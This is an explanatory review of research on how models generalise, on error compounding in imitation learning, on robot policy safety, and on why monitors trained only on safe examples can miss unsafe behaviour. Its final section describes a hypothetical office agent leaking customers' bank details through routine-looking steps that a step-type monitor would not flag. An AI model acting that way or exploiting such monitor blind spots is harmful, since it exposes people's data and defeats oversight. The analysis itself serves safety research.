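Suppose the base model copies a string unchanged, one specialist replaces every A with B, and another replaces every C with D. When the next letter of the input is A, the base model and the C-to-D specialist both give B a probability of 0.01, while the A-to-B specialist gives it 0.98. The formula gives 0.01 × (0.98/0.01) × (0.01/0.01) = 0.98. When the next letter is C, the formula gives D a high probability in the same way, so the combined model makes both replacements, although none of the three models learned to make both.

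The proof requires that all the models give non-zero probability to the same outputs, and that the following conditions hold:

- The positions in the output divide into separate sets, one for each specialist and one for the base model.
- Under the base model, the tokens in different sets are independent of each other. Under each specialist, the tokens in its own set are independent of all the rest.
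- Outside its own set, each specialist behaves exactly like the base model.

At any position, at most one ratio then differs from 1, so the combined model matches the model responsible for that position. If two specialists affect the same token, the formula can give badly wrong results. Suppose the base model gives A a probability of 0.99 and B 0.01, while two specialists each give both letters 0.5. The combined model then gives B a probability of 99%, although neither specialist favours it.

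A second theorem allows the choice of skill to depend on the text so far. For example, a trigonometric proof may need both the identity sin²x + cos²x = 1, which one specialist knows, and the identity sec²x − tan²x = 1, which another knows. Each specialist may differ from the base model in only one stretch of the proof, and these stretches must not overlap. A third theorem covers skills that affect every word, such as writing styles, if they separate in this way after a smooth, reversible change of variables. All three results extend to longer outputs if the conditions hold at the greater length and each model still performs its own task at that length.

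Kumar and colleagues tried the formula on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with one specialist for mathematics and one for programming. On school mathematics the combination scored 41.2%, against 50.2% for the mathematics specialist and 3.2% for the programming specialist. On a programming test it scored 30.5%, better than either specialist. The drop in the mathematics score suggests that the conditions held only approximately. Combining more than two specialists made the text much worse. The theorems do not explain why ordinary pretraining would give a single network skills that separate so cleanly. They also do not show that a correct combination is safe, since harmless skills can combine into a harmful result.

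### Few training tasks or many

To study new tasks under controlled conditions, researchers often use in-context linear regression. The prompt lists pairs of inputs and outputs, followed by one more input whose output the model must predict. In every pair the output is

y = w · x + noise

where w is a list of numbers that stays the same throughout the prompt. Each choice of w counts as a different task. The model must estimate w from the pairs, because its weights do not change.

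*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of linear regression tasks used to train a Transformer. With few tasks, the Transformer predicted as if only those tasks existed. Above a number called the task diversity threshold, it behaved much like ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any weight vector w.

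Suppose, for example, that training contained only tasks with slopes w = 1 and w = 3, and that a new prompt shows the points (1, 2.2) and (2, 4.4), which lie on a line of slope 2.2. If the noise has variance 1, a predictor restricted to the two training tasks gives a weight of 88% to w = 3 and 12% to w = 1, for an average slope of 2.76. Ridge regression, here with a normal prior on w with mean 0 and variance 1, estimates a slope of 1.83. As more points on the same line arrive, the ridge estimate approaches the correct 2.2, while the other predictor's estimate approaches 3.

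### Tasks from outside the training range

The new tasks in these experiments came from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead withheld a whole region of tasks from training. They made each w an arrow of length 1, so the possible tasks formed a sphere, in most experiments in ten-dimensional space. They trained only on arrows within an angle φ of a fixed direction. They trained 12 models, with φ ranging from 15° to 180°, gave them 50 examples per prompt, and tested them on tasks from narrow bands across the whole sphere.

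When φ was below about 120°, the models did well only on tasks from their training region. Above that angle, they did about equally well on all tasks, including those almost directly opposite the centre of the training region. With noisy data the threshold rose to about 135°, and a classification task had a similar one. Networks with two, three and ten layers all had the same threshold.

In ten dimensions, a training region of 120° leaves out only about 6% of the sphere, and each task it leaves out is the exact negative of one it includes. However, the threshold was about the same in three dimensions, where the same angle leaves out a quarter of the sphere, so the share of tasks in training does not explain the threshold. The success is also statistically surprising, because the best possible predictor for the training tasks would never estimate a w outside the training region. The Transformers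 did better than that predictor outside the region because they had failed to learn this limit.

Specialisation also helped when the prompt contained only a few examples. Models with a narrow training region then made better predictions inside it than ordinary least squares, which uses no information about where w is likely to be. In a further set of 480 models, Goddard and colleagues varied the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048, as well as the angle. Models needed both many tasks and a wide region to do well everywhere. Those with few tasks spread over a wide region did badly even on new tasks within it, and those with many tasks in a narrow region did well only there.

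Changes to the inputs x can cause failures even when the tasks stay the same. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer Transformer trained on inputs that are each one of K perpendicular vectors. To predict the output for one of these vectors, the model should attend to earlier occurrences of the same vector. If the test inputs are perpendicular to all the training inputs, every attention score is zero, so attention is spread evenly and the model does no better than a random guess. The score for a correct match is also zero when the input is a mixture of all the training vectors in equal parts. A circuit that checks whether inputs are the same therefore generalises only to inputs that differ in ways it learned to detect during training.

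### Fit against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why training leads Transformers either to memorise their training tasks or to generalise beyond them. The paper compares Transformers with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor considers only the tasks in the training set, while the generalising predictor considers every task that could have come from the same source. In regression, classification and a game of guessing the next ball from an urn, the Transformers usually behaved much like one of the two.

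On training tasks, the memorising predictor nearly always has the lower loss. However, it must store every task, which makes it more complex. Wurgaft and colleagues combine these two facts in a formula for the logarithm of the odds that the model memorises:

log-odds = c × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the other predictor's, and ΔC is how much more complex it is. The paper estimates complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data and measuring the size of the result, to approximate the length of the shortest program. The constants c and α, and a third constant within ΔC, come from fitting the formula to the behaviour of trained models. The formula describes the model's output as an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted according to the odds.

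Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the model generalises. The advantage in loss counts for more as training continues, and the model may then start to memorise and lose an ability it had. Adding tasks delays this change in two ways, because the memorising predictor becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks. The odds are even when

N = (ΔC / (c × ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

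If α were 0.5, doubling the extra complexity and halving the advantage in loss would make the change take 16 times as long. This delay would explain the task diversity threshold, because with enough tasks, training ends before memorisation takes over.

With only three fitted constants, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the Transformers' predictions in regression and matched 92% of their predictions in classification. It also correctly predicted that the time to memorisation rises more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Transformers with wider feedforward networks memorised more, which is consistent with a weaker penalty for complexity in larger models. But the formula has been fitted to behaviour on training tasks and not yet extended to new ones, and compressed size is only a rough guide to complexity for a Transformer.

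### Four phases and their circuits

Gibson and colleagues identified the circuits behind the two strategies. They trained a two-layer Transformer on sequences of ten symbols produced by K different Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one, so each chain amounts to a table of probabilities and counts as one task. Depending on K and the length of training, the model was in one of four phases:

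| Phase | How the model predicts the next symbol | Main circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising, single symbols | From how often each symbol has occurred so far | The first layer averages over the sequence |
| Generalising, pairs | From what has followed the current symbol so far | Induction head |
| Memorising, single symbols | Identifies the training chain from symbol counts and uses its stored table | The first layer averages, and the feedforward networks retrieve the table |
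| Memorising, pairs | Identifies the training chain from pairs of neighbouring symbols and uses its stored table | Task recognition head |

A task recognition head condenses the sequence into one vector that indicates which chain produced it. The first layer and its feedforward network turn each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector, the second attention layer averages these vectors, and the last feedforward network uses the average to retrieve the right probabilities. To check this, the researchers took the average from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the model processed a sequence from another. The model then predicted according to the first chain.

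All models began by counting single symbols. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorised them, while those trained on more chains abruptly formed an induction head and could predict sequences from chains they had never encountered. Up to an estimated 7,000 chains, memorisation eventually replaced this ability. Above that number, the model seems unable to store the chains, so it should keep generalising however long training lasts. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, and a different method gave about 5,000.

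The lower threshold depends partly on how quickly training builds each of the competing circuits. When Gibson and colleagues slowed only the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by telling the model which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold. Slowing a circuit's learning changes neither how well it would eventually fit the data nor how complex it is, so the balance of fit and complexity cannot fully explain the threshold.

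In a smaller model without an induction head, the task recognition head also learned to generalise, as long as its vector was large enough to hold a full table of probabilities and training included enough chains. The two circuits therefore do not correspond exactly to memorising and generalising.

### Do Transformers prefer simple rules?

In several of these experiments the model learned something simple first, picking up common symbols before copying, or single symbols before pairs. Deep Transformers also typically learn the effects of a few interacting inputs before those of many, according to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews evidence that Transformers tend to learn functions whose output rarely changes when one input changes, and that they do so more strongly than LSTMs,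 an older type of network for sequences. These findings, and the success of short programs in predicting length generalisation, are good evidence that Transformers are biased towards some kind of simplicity.

The bias does not always lead to the correct rule. In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), Transformers trained on examples with noisy inputs tended towards the function that best predicted the noisy data, and only some came close to the true function behind it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes the bias as so extreme that researchers can construct data sets on which Transformers fail to learn from noisy examples.

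A rule that is simple for people may also be hard for a Transformer, as in the periodicity experiments of Liu and colleagues described above. The rule was to repeat two short patterns until they ended together, then add them digit by digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For example, 1 2 3 and 1 2 give 2 4 4 3 3 5. The same rule applies to patterns of any length, but the Transformer's accuracy fell from 94.7% on pairs of lengths seen in training to 29.8% on withheld pairs, and to 22.6% when a length was outside the training range of 4 to 14 digits. A second task that combined two periodic patterns gave similar results.

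The Transformer had therefore found some other way to fit the training data. Liu and colleagues argue that this happened because a common relative positional encoding cannot represent the repetition of a rule. Their argument leaves out what attention and the feedforward networks could add, and they did not let the models write out intermediate steps. The results still show that the length of a rule's description in words or code is a poor measure of how simple the rule is for a Transformer.

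### Breadth of data as the explanation

Another explanation for the success of large models is that their training data are so broad that little is really new to them. The CLIP experiment above showed that this accounts for part of that model's performance. Goddard and colleagues object that there will always be tasks a model has not encountered.

In the periodicity task of Liu and colleagues, denser training data helped the model with withheld pairs but did not teach it the rule. When the same number of examples covered fewer lengths and left out only two pairs, accuracy on the withheld pairs rose to 56.5%, but accuracy outside the training range hardly changed. Increasing the number of layers from three to seven raised accuracy to 57.2% on withheld pairs and to 32.7% outside the range.

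In other experiments, training on more varied segments, chains and regression tasks did lead models to learn a general rule, which succeeded on cases still absent from the training data. The variety made memorisation slower or less efficient than the general solution. A large language model's success on a new prompt may therefore come from similar examples in its training data, or from a general circuit that it built because the data was varied. Experiments that removed induction heads suggest that one model can rely on both. The models could sort objects into named categories without those heads, but needed them when arbitrary symbols replaced the names.

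## Acting for many steps on copied behaviour

Most of the experiments above gave a model an input and graded its answer. A robot policy partly creates its own inputs, because each movement changes what its cameras show next. A chatbot does too, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. One mistake can therefore put a cloned policy in a situation its demonstrations don't cover, as with the misaligned grasp mentioned earlier.

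### How one mistake can spoil the rest of a task

Ordinary prediction theory assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that imitation breaks this assumption, and derived an upper bound on the resulting loss in performance. This bound grows with the square of the task's length.

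Let a task have T steps. Let e be the chance, at each step, that the policy picks a wrong action in a situation that the demonstrator would reach. The loss is the number of steps that go wrong. Until its first mistake the policy is still in the demonstrator's situations, so the chance that the first mistake falls on step t is at most e. In the worst case it spoils that step and all the later ones, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding these up for every t gives

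loss ≤ e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2

For e = 0.01 and T = 100, this bound is about 50 steps, whereas a model answering 100 separate questions with the same error rate would get one wrong on average. At T = 200 the bound is 201, which is more than the number of steps, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is somewhat loose because it doesn't account for the fact that a first mistake at step 80 requires 79 correct steps before it. If mistakes are independent and every one is fatal, the expected loss over 100 steps is about 37 steps.

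The argument requires that the loss at each step is at most 1 and that e holds at every step. If e is only an average over the steps, the mistakes may cluster at the start, and the bound rises to eT². The argument also doesn't account for recovery, which is usually possible when a car drifts slightly out of its lane but not when it drives off a cliff. Foster and colleagues note that the quadratic growth can occur in a task with only three states.

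One remedy is to let the policy act during training and ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations the policy reaches. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, does this repeatedly. If a single wrong action adds at most μ to the loss when the demonstrator takes over afterwards, the total loss is at most μeT, where e is now the error rate in the policy's own situations. With μ = 3, the example above gives 3 steps instead of 50. But a demonstrator has to be available throughout training, and the policy has to be allowed to act while it is only half-trained.

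### When the length of the task stops mattering

The classic bound takes the error rate as given. Foster and colleagues asked instead how many demonstrations a learner needs, and found that behaviour cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of complete demonstrations, R is the largest total reward a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The number of steps does not appear in the bound, so with a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 1,400 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most a tenth of R whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

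The proof treats each run as a whole:

1. Minimising the average of −log p(action | history) brings the policy's distribution over complete trajectories close to the demonstrator's. The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/n.
2. This difference limits the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run.
3. That chance is the same whichever of them is in control, because their runs are identical until the first disagreement.
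4. A run that contains a disagreement loses at most R.

Ross and Bagnell's bound remains correct. A longer demonstration also contains more decisions to learn from, which can lower the error rate per step as T grows.

The result depends on several assumptions. The candidate policies must include the demonstrator's own, and training must find the one that fits best. The demonstrator must always take the same action in the same situation. The policy must use the same weights at every step, as a Transformer does, because a separate rule for each step would make log |Π| grow with T. R must stay fixed as T grows. If every step can earn a point, R equals T, so the shortfall grows in proportion to T.

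When the demonstrator acts partly at random, the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n. In that case, if each step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed may grow with T². In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not make the imitator worse. Small language models gave similar but less clear-cut results.

The assumption that the learner can represent the demonstrator's behaviour is often false for real robots. A person who steers a robot arm by remote control may see things that the arm's cameras do not, or make movements that the arm cannot reproduce. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that the learner must then make some mistakes, and that it has to interact with the environment to find out which ones have serious consequences.

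### Continuous actions

A further difficulty is that an imitator will almost never exactly match a continuous action, such as a steering angle or joint speed. If a driver turns the wheel by 3.217 degrees, the imitator might turn it by 3.216. A measure that counts only exact matches then marks nearly every step as wrong, which makes the guarantee of Foster and colleagues useless for these actions. The natural alternative is to measure the distance between the actions, but the effect of a small difference depends on how the physical system responds to it.

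Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that a copied policy's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that look harmless. In their hard cases, the policy's error when it acts for T steps is at least about 1.05^T times its error on the demonstrations, until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

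They assume the following:

- The learner has only the recorded demonstrations and does not know how the system responds to actions.
- The demonstrator is smooth and deterministic.
- The system is stable, so the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, both when it runs by itself and when the demonstrator controls it.
- The imitator is also smooth, looks only at the current state, and adds at most a kind of random noise that is the same in every state.

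The proof uses two possible systems, each with a demonstrator that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. A learner can't tell from the recordings which system is real. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate either demonstrator. Any simple policy that copies the demonstrations well therefore amplifies errors in at least one of the systems. This holds for every training method that uses only recordings, including reinforcement learning on recorded data. In a simulation of such a system, ordinary behaviour cloning ended up further off course than random actions.

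The theorem shows that such cases exist, but most tasks may be easier. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, and its imitator did not get worse on longer runs. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behaviour cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator keeps the system stable. More complex policies can also avoid these failures. In their simulation, a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise, did better than ordinary cloning. Action chunking, where the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before taking a new observation, improved results further. But they proved that if the system itself may be unstable, no policy learned from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in error in every case.

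Researchers disagree about why chunking works. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) attributes its benefit to greater stability when policy and system interact. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) argues that the main reason is that a chunk relies on an earlier observation, which has had less time to drift from the training data. The 2025 paper also shows that adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording can replace DAgger's repeated questions, because the recordings then include recoveries from small errors.

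### Copying a correlate of the action

A policy can also match the demonstrations by relying on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of on what causes it. This failure is called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving policy whose camera view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on. The same network trained with the dashboard covered has to use the road, and drives well.

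Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes once, for 50 of them. The brake light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the frames where braking starts and ends, and right on the other 99.8%. When the policy drives the car, the light is off at first, so the policy does not brake. The light then stays off, and the car never brakes.

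Average accuracy per frame barely reflects this fault, but the rule is wrong at least once in every recording that contains any braking. Foster and colleagues' reasoning therefore implies that enough demonstrations should rule it out, if the network can recognise a pedestrian and training finds the best-fitting policy. Experiments only partly support this. When de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in simple control tasks and Atari games, some policies needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it, and others failed completely. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse.

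De Haan and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Wang and others, who trained two driving policies for a realistic video game. The policy that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than the one that didn't. But when it drove the car, it went only about half as far and had about twice as many collisions, averaging 6.5 against 3.4, although the number of collisions varied widely.

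*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studied policies that see their own recent past and learn to repeat their previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists newer versions of the problem, such as robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Most cases have needed their own fix, and the paper finds no evidence that any of these fixes works for other cases. The general solution is to intervene on the suspected cause. If someone switches the light on by hand and the driver does not brake, the light cannot be the cause. De Haan and colleagues used interventions to search for the true causes, either by questioning the demonstrator or by trying out policies and recording their rewards, so both of their methods need more than recorded demonstrations.

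### Imitators that beat their demonstrators

A policy that departs from its demonstrators can outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in records of online chess games, using only games from players up to a maximum rating for each model. The models with maximums of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. A third model, with a maximum of 1500, did not outperform the players in its data.

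The gain came from the way the program chose moves. Sampling at temperature τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling, so a low temperature favours the most probable move. Suppose three players each find the right move in a position 60% of the time and otherwise make a blunder that the other two never make. A model that copies all three equally gives the right move a probability of 60% and each blunder about 13%. At a temperature of 0.5 the right move rises to about 87%, and near zero the model almost always plays it, as if the players had chosen the move by majority vote.

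Zhang and colleagues proved that in their idealised setting, a model needs a low temperature to outscore the best player it imitates. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator of a group of players gets their average score, which can't be higher than the best player's. In the experiments, the stronger play appeared at a temperature of 0.001. Lowering the temperature from 1 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions, where it presumably prevented a blunder.

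A majority vote removes only mistakes that the players don't share. If most of them prefer the same blunder, a low temperature makes the model play it every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why the third model failed to improve, since the games of players rated up to 1500 were less varied in their moves. By the same reasoning, a low temperature might remove rare lapses from mostly careful demonstrations, but would preserve a common bad habit.

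*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two other ways a model can outperform its sources. The model can combine the knowledge of specialists who each write mainly about what they know, or it can put together facts that no single source combined. The paper attributes the second ability to the model's preference for simple rules and to varied training data, as in the experiments on new combinations above.

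### Robots in new homes

Robot policies now provide evidence from outside simulations. Many are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model in three real homes that were not in its training data. Given an instruction such as "place the dishes in the sink", the model chose its own intermediate steps and worked for two to five minutes at a time. It consistently made progress on the tasks, and could also carry out cleaning jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes.

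To see where this ability came from, Black and colleagues varied the number of locations in the household training data from 3 to 104 but kept the number of training samples the same. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as one trained on the test homes. Adding locations also made the model better at picking up kinds of object it had never handled, though this improved more slowly than its handling of new examples of familiar kinds.

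Household recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training, and the rest came from other robots, laboratory tasks and the web. Models trained only on the household data did much worse, even when those data came from the test homes. Web data helped most with unfamiliar kinds of object. These results fit the earlier evidence on breadth of data.

However, these tests scored the robot on the share of each task it completed, which does not measure safety. The robot also had no separate collision detection, so avoiding furniture and people depended entirely on the policy.

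*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured success and safety separately for 24 robot policies in simulation. Violations of its safety rules included contact forces above 200 newtons, pushing a bystander object more than 5 mm, and tilting a held object more than 15 degrees. On tabletop tasks, 15 policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, but each broke a rule in 18–28% of its runs. In simulated kitchens, each policy broke a rule in 38–56% of its successful runs. Among five kitchen policies, success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, but about half of each policy's runs were safe.

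The rates depend on where the limits are set, and some rules may not suit every task. In one kitchen task, every successful run broke a rule under every policy tested. On a small physical arm, where Fan and colleagues could check only two types of rule, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe. These figures show that success at a task is a poor guide to safety, but they do not separate faults the policies copied from faults they added.

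### Whether safe demonstrations give a safe policy

Developers often assume that a policy cloned from safe trajectories will itself be safe, as Tölle and colleagues noted. One version of this assumption follows from the theorem of Foster and colleagues. Suppose a run earns a reward of 1 if every step is safe and 0 otherwise. A safe demonstrator always earns 1, and R is 1, so the chance that the imitator does something unsafe during a run is at most 8 log(2|Π|/δ) / n. With the million candidate policies from before, 1,400 safe demonstrations lower this limit to 10%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 140 million demonstrations.

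The argument needs these premises:

1. The demonstrations are safe by the standard that will apply in use. None of the results above refutes this, but selecting successful runs does not ensure it, as Fan and colleagues' figures show.
2. The learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, and training finds it. Differences between human and robot senses break the first half of this premise, and causal confusion breaks the second.
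3. The policy hardly ever departs from the demonstrator during a whole run. A low average loss does not establish this, since the brake-light rule is right on 99.8% of frames.
4. When actions are continuous, small departures have small consequences. The systems of Simchowitz and colleagues violate this premise.
5. The situations at the start of each run come from the same distribution as in the demonstrations. Any new home or new obstacle can violate this one.

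The success of π0.5 in new homes shows that a policy can still do its task when the last premise fails. Avoiding new obstacles seems to be harder. *VLA-Stem* (2026) fine-tuned a policy for a real robot arm on 50 demonstrations per task. When the researchers added still or moving obstacles, the arm collided with them in 73–100% of trials. *VLSA* (2025) reports that a version of π0.5 also drove straight into obstacles when it was run, without further training, on the type of robot that had supplied its data.

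*Can Explicit Physical Feasibility Benefit VLA Learning?* (2026) trained a policy on 40 recordings, then tested it with the obstacle moved slightly. Only 23% of runs were both safe and successful by one of the paper's measures. Adding a training signal about which movements were physically feasible raised this to 43%.

Policies can fail even in scenes like those they were trained on. Tölle and colleagues also fine-tuned Octo, another general-purpose robot policy, on 500 safe demonstrations of hitting a puck in simulated air hockey. The puck started from random positions in both training and testing. As fine-tuning went on, the policy scored more goals but continued to violate constraints such as keeping the mallet on the table's surface.

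The remedies all add information about danger that the safe demonstrations lack. Tölle and colleagues passed each action through a safety layer, which changes any movement that would break a constraint. With this layer, Octo broke no constraints in simulation and scored about as often as before. The layer needs a model of the robot and a formula for every constraint, so an engineer must know in advance what to forbid. *VLA-Stem* instead trained a separate safety policy in simulation, which cut collisions to 20–40% and raised task success from at most 20% to 47–60%. Other researchers use alarms that stop a robot when its run no longer resembles successful ones.

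Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful runs by π0.5 on one set of tabletop tasks, with one safe and one unsafe run in each pair, and trained the model to prefer the safe one. The share of safe runs rose from 85% to an average of 91%, with almost no drop in the success rate. Tölle and colleagues consider it undesirable to rely on data in this way, because someone has to record unsafe behaviour before a policy can learn to tell it from safe behaviour.

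## The difference between unfamiliar, improbable and unsafe

An alarm that stops a robot when its run looks unusual is useful only if unusual runs tend to be dangerous. Every monitor built from safe examples alone relies on a similar assumption, which links three different properties:

- A case is unfamiliar if it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. This is the meaning of OOD.
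- A case is improbable if the trained model gives it a probability or density below some threshold, p(x) < τ.
- An action is unsafe if the chance of harm after it, in the situation where it occurs, exceeds a limit that people have set, P(harm | situation, action) > h.

Whether a case is unfamiliar depends on where it came from, which may not be clear from the case itself. Whether it is improbable depends on the model and its input. Whether it is unsafe depends on what happens in the world and on the limit h. Safe-only training data contain no example that exceeds this limit.

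### Four cases

| Case | Unfamiliar? | Improbable? | Unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot lifts a cup of a new colour | Yes | The image may be, the lift need not be | No |
| A worker's hand is in a machine when a robot pulls the usual lever | The lever is familiar, the combination is not | Only if the model's input shows the hand | Yes |
| An office agent leaks a file through routine steps | No single step is | Not step by step | Yes |
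| A robot knocks over a vase that no demonstrator ever knocked over | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cup example shows that an unfamiliar case can be both safe and probable. A policy that has learned to lift red, blue and white cups may assign a high probability to lifting a green one. A monitor that scores camera images might stop the robot, while one that scores actions would let it continue.

In the lever case, the answer depends on what the demonstrations contain. The quantity of interest is

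p(lever | hand) = p(lever and hand) / p(hand)

If the recordings include workers reaching into the machine, and nobody pulls the lever at those moments, the formula gives zero and a model can learn it. If no recording shows a hand in the machine, the formula gives 0/0, so any value is consistent with the data. A policy that pulls the lever 99% of the time after a part is loaded may keep doing so when a hand is in the machine.

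The leak consists of opening a document, converting it to PDF, attaching it to a message and sending it to an outside address. Staff do this every day with brochures, but this document lists customers' bank details. A monitor that scores only the type of each step has nothing to flag. A monitor that also scores the document's contents may flag the leak, but only if the training data show that staff handle such documents differently.

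Improbable cases can also be familiar and safe. If one demonstrator in a thousand lifts cups with the left hand, a left-handed lift is improbable, although it comes from the training distribution and harms nobody.

### What a missing action means

Knocking over the vase is the only one of the four cases that is clearly unfamiliar, improbable and unsafe. The example comes from an online forum post about agents built from generative models, which are trained to produce data resembling their training data. The post argued that people dislike broken vases, so demonstrators never knock one over, and a model that imitates them is unlikely to do so either. A reply pointed out that the model may predict badly in situations unlike those in its training data. If the robot accidentally moves closer to the vase than any demonstrator did, its next action could be almost anything.

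Even where the model's predictions are good, the absence of an action has more than one possible explanation. Imagine a thousand recordings of people working in a kitchen. None of them shows a person doing any of these things:

- knocking over the vase, which is forbidden
- tapping the wall three times with a spoon, which is pointless
- unplugging a smoking toaster, because no toaster ever smoked

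None of the three actions appears in the training data. A monitor that blocks every action missing from the data would protect the vase, but it would also prevent harmless tapping and let the toaster burn.

It helps somewhat to count how often people could have taken an action as well as how often they did. If demonstrators passed within reach of the vase in all thousand recordings and never knocked it over, we can be 95% confident that they knock it over in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such recordings. No recording includes a smoking toaster, so the data give no estimate for that situation. These counts separate actions people passed up from actions they never had occasion to take. They don't separate forbidden actions from pointless ones, since people also had a thousand opportunities to tap the wall. A detour around the vase would suggest that demonstrators wanted to avoid something, but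 it might have been a wet floor.

### The likeliest sequence almost never occurs

Many monitors flag cases with low likelihood, the probability or density that the model assigns to them. But low likelihood is a poor test even of unfamiliarity. Suppose the training data are records of 100 coin tosses, and each coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads. All heads has probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Any one sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails has probability 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰. The first probability is larger by a factor of

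(0.9 / 0.1)¹⁰ = 9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion

A record of 100 heads is therefore the most probable single sequence, yet it almost never occurs. About 17 trillion different sequences have 90 heads, and together they make up 13% of all records. A person who received a record of 100 heads would have good reason to suspect that somebody had switched the coins, but a monitor that flags low likelihood would rate it the least suspicious record possible.

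Likelihood also falls as a sequence gets longer. If each step an agent takes has probability 0.5, a four-step leak has probability 1/16, while a harmless 20-step task has probability of about one in a million. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of steps removes this effect but doesn't solve the problem with the coins.

The sequences that do occur form the typical set. For a sequence of N independent draws from the same distribution, the definition is

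H − ε ≤ −(1/N) log p(x₁, …, x_N) ≤ H + ε

where H is the entropy, the average value of −log p for a single draw, and ε is a small margin. For these coins, H is 0.469 bits per toss (using logarithms to base 2). A sequence with 90 heads has exactly this value, whereas all heads has 0.152. With ε = 0.2, the typical set contains the sequences with 84 to 96 heads, which make up about 97% of all records. For any fixed ε, this share approaches 100% as N grows.

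Continuous data behave the same way. A standard normal distribution in d dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d from it. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so for a distribution over such images this distance is about 55. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a normal distribution centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but samples never resemble it.

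### Image models that preferred foreign images

A density model can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to new images of the kind it was trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, an image generator that can calculate exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured its average −log p per colour value in bits, where a lower score means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.464, while photographs of house numbers from the SVHN data set scored 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the SVHN photographs scored about 3,300 bits lower per image. This result undermined the suggestion, which researchers had made since the 1990s, that a density model could protect a classifier by rejecting low-density inputs.

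Two other types of generative model gave the same result, as did several other pairs of data sets, including celebrity faces and house numbers. Stopping training early did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. In a simplified version of Glow, the averages and variances of the two data sets could explain the gap.

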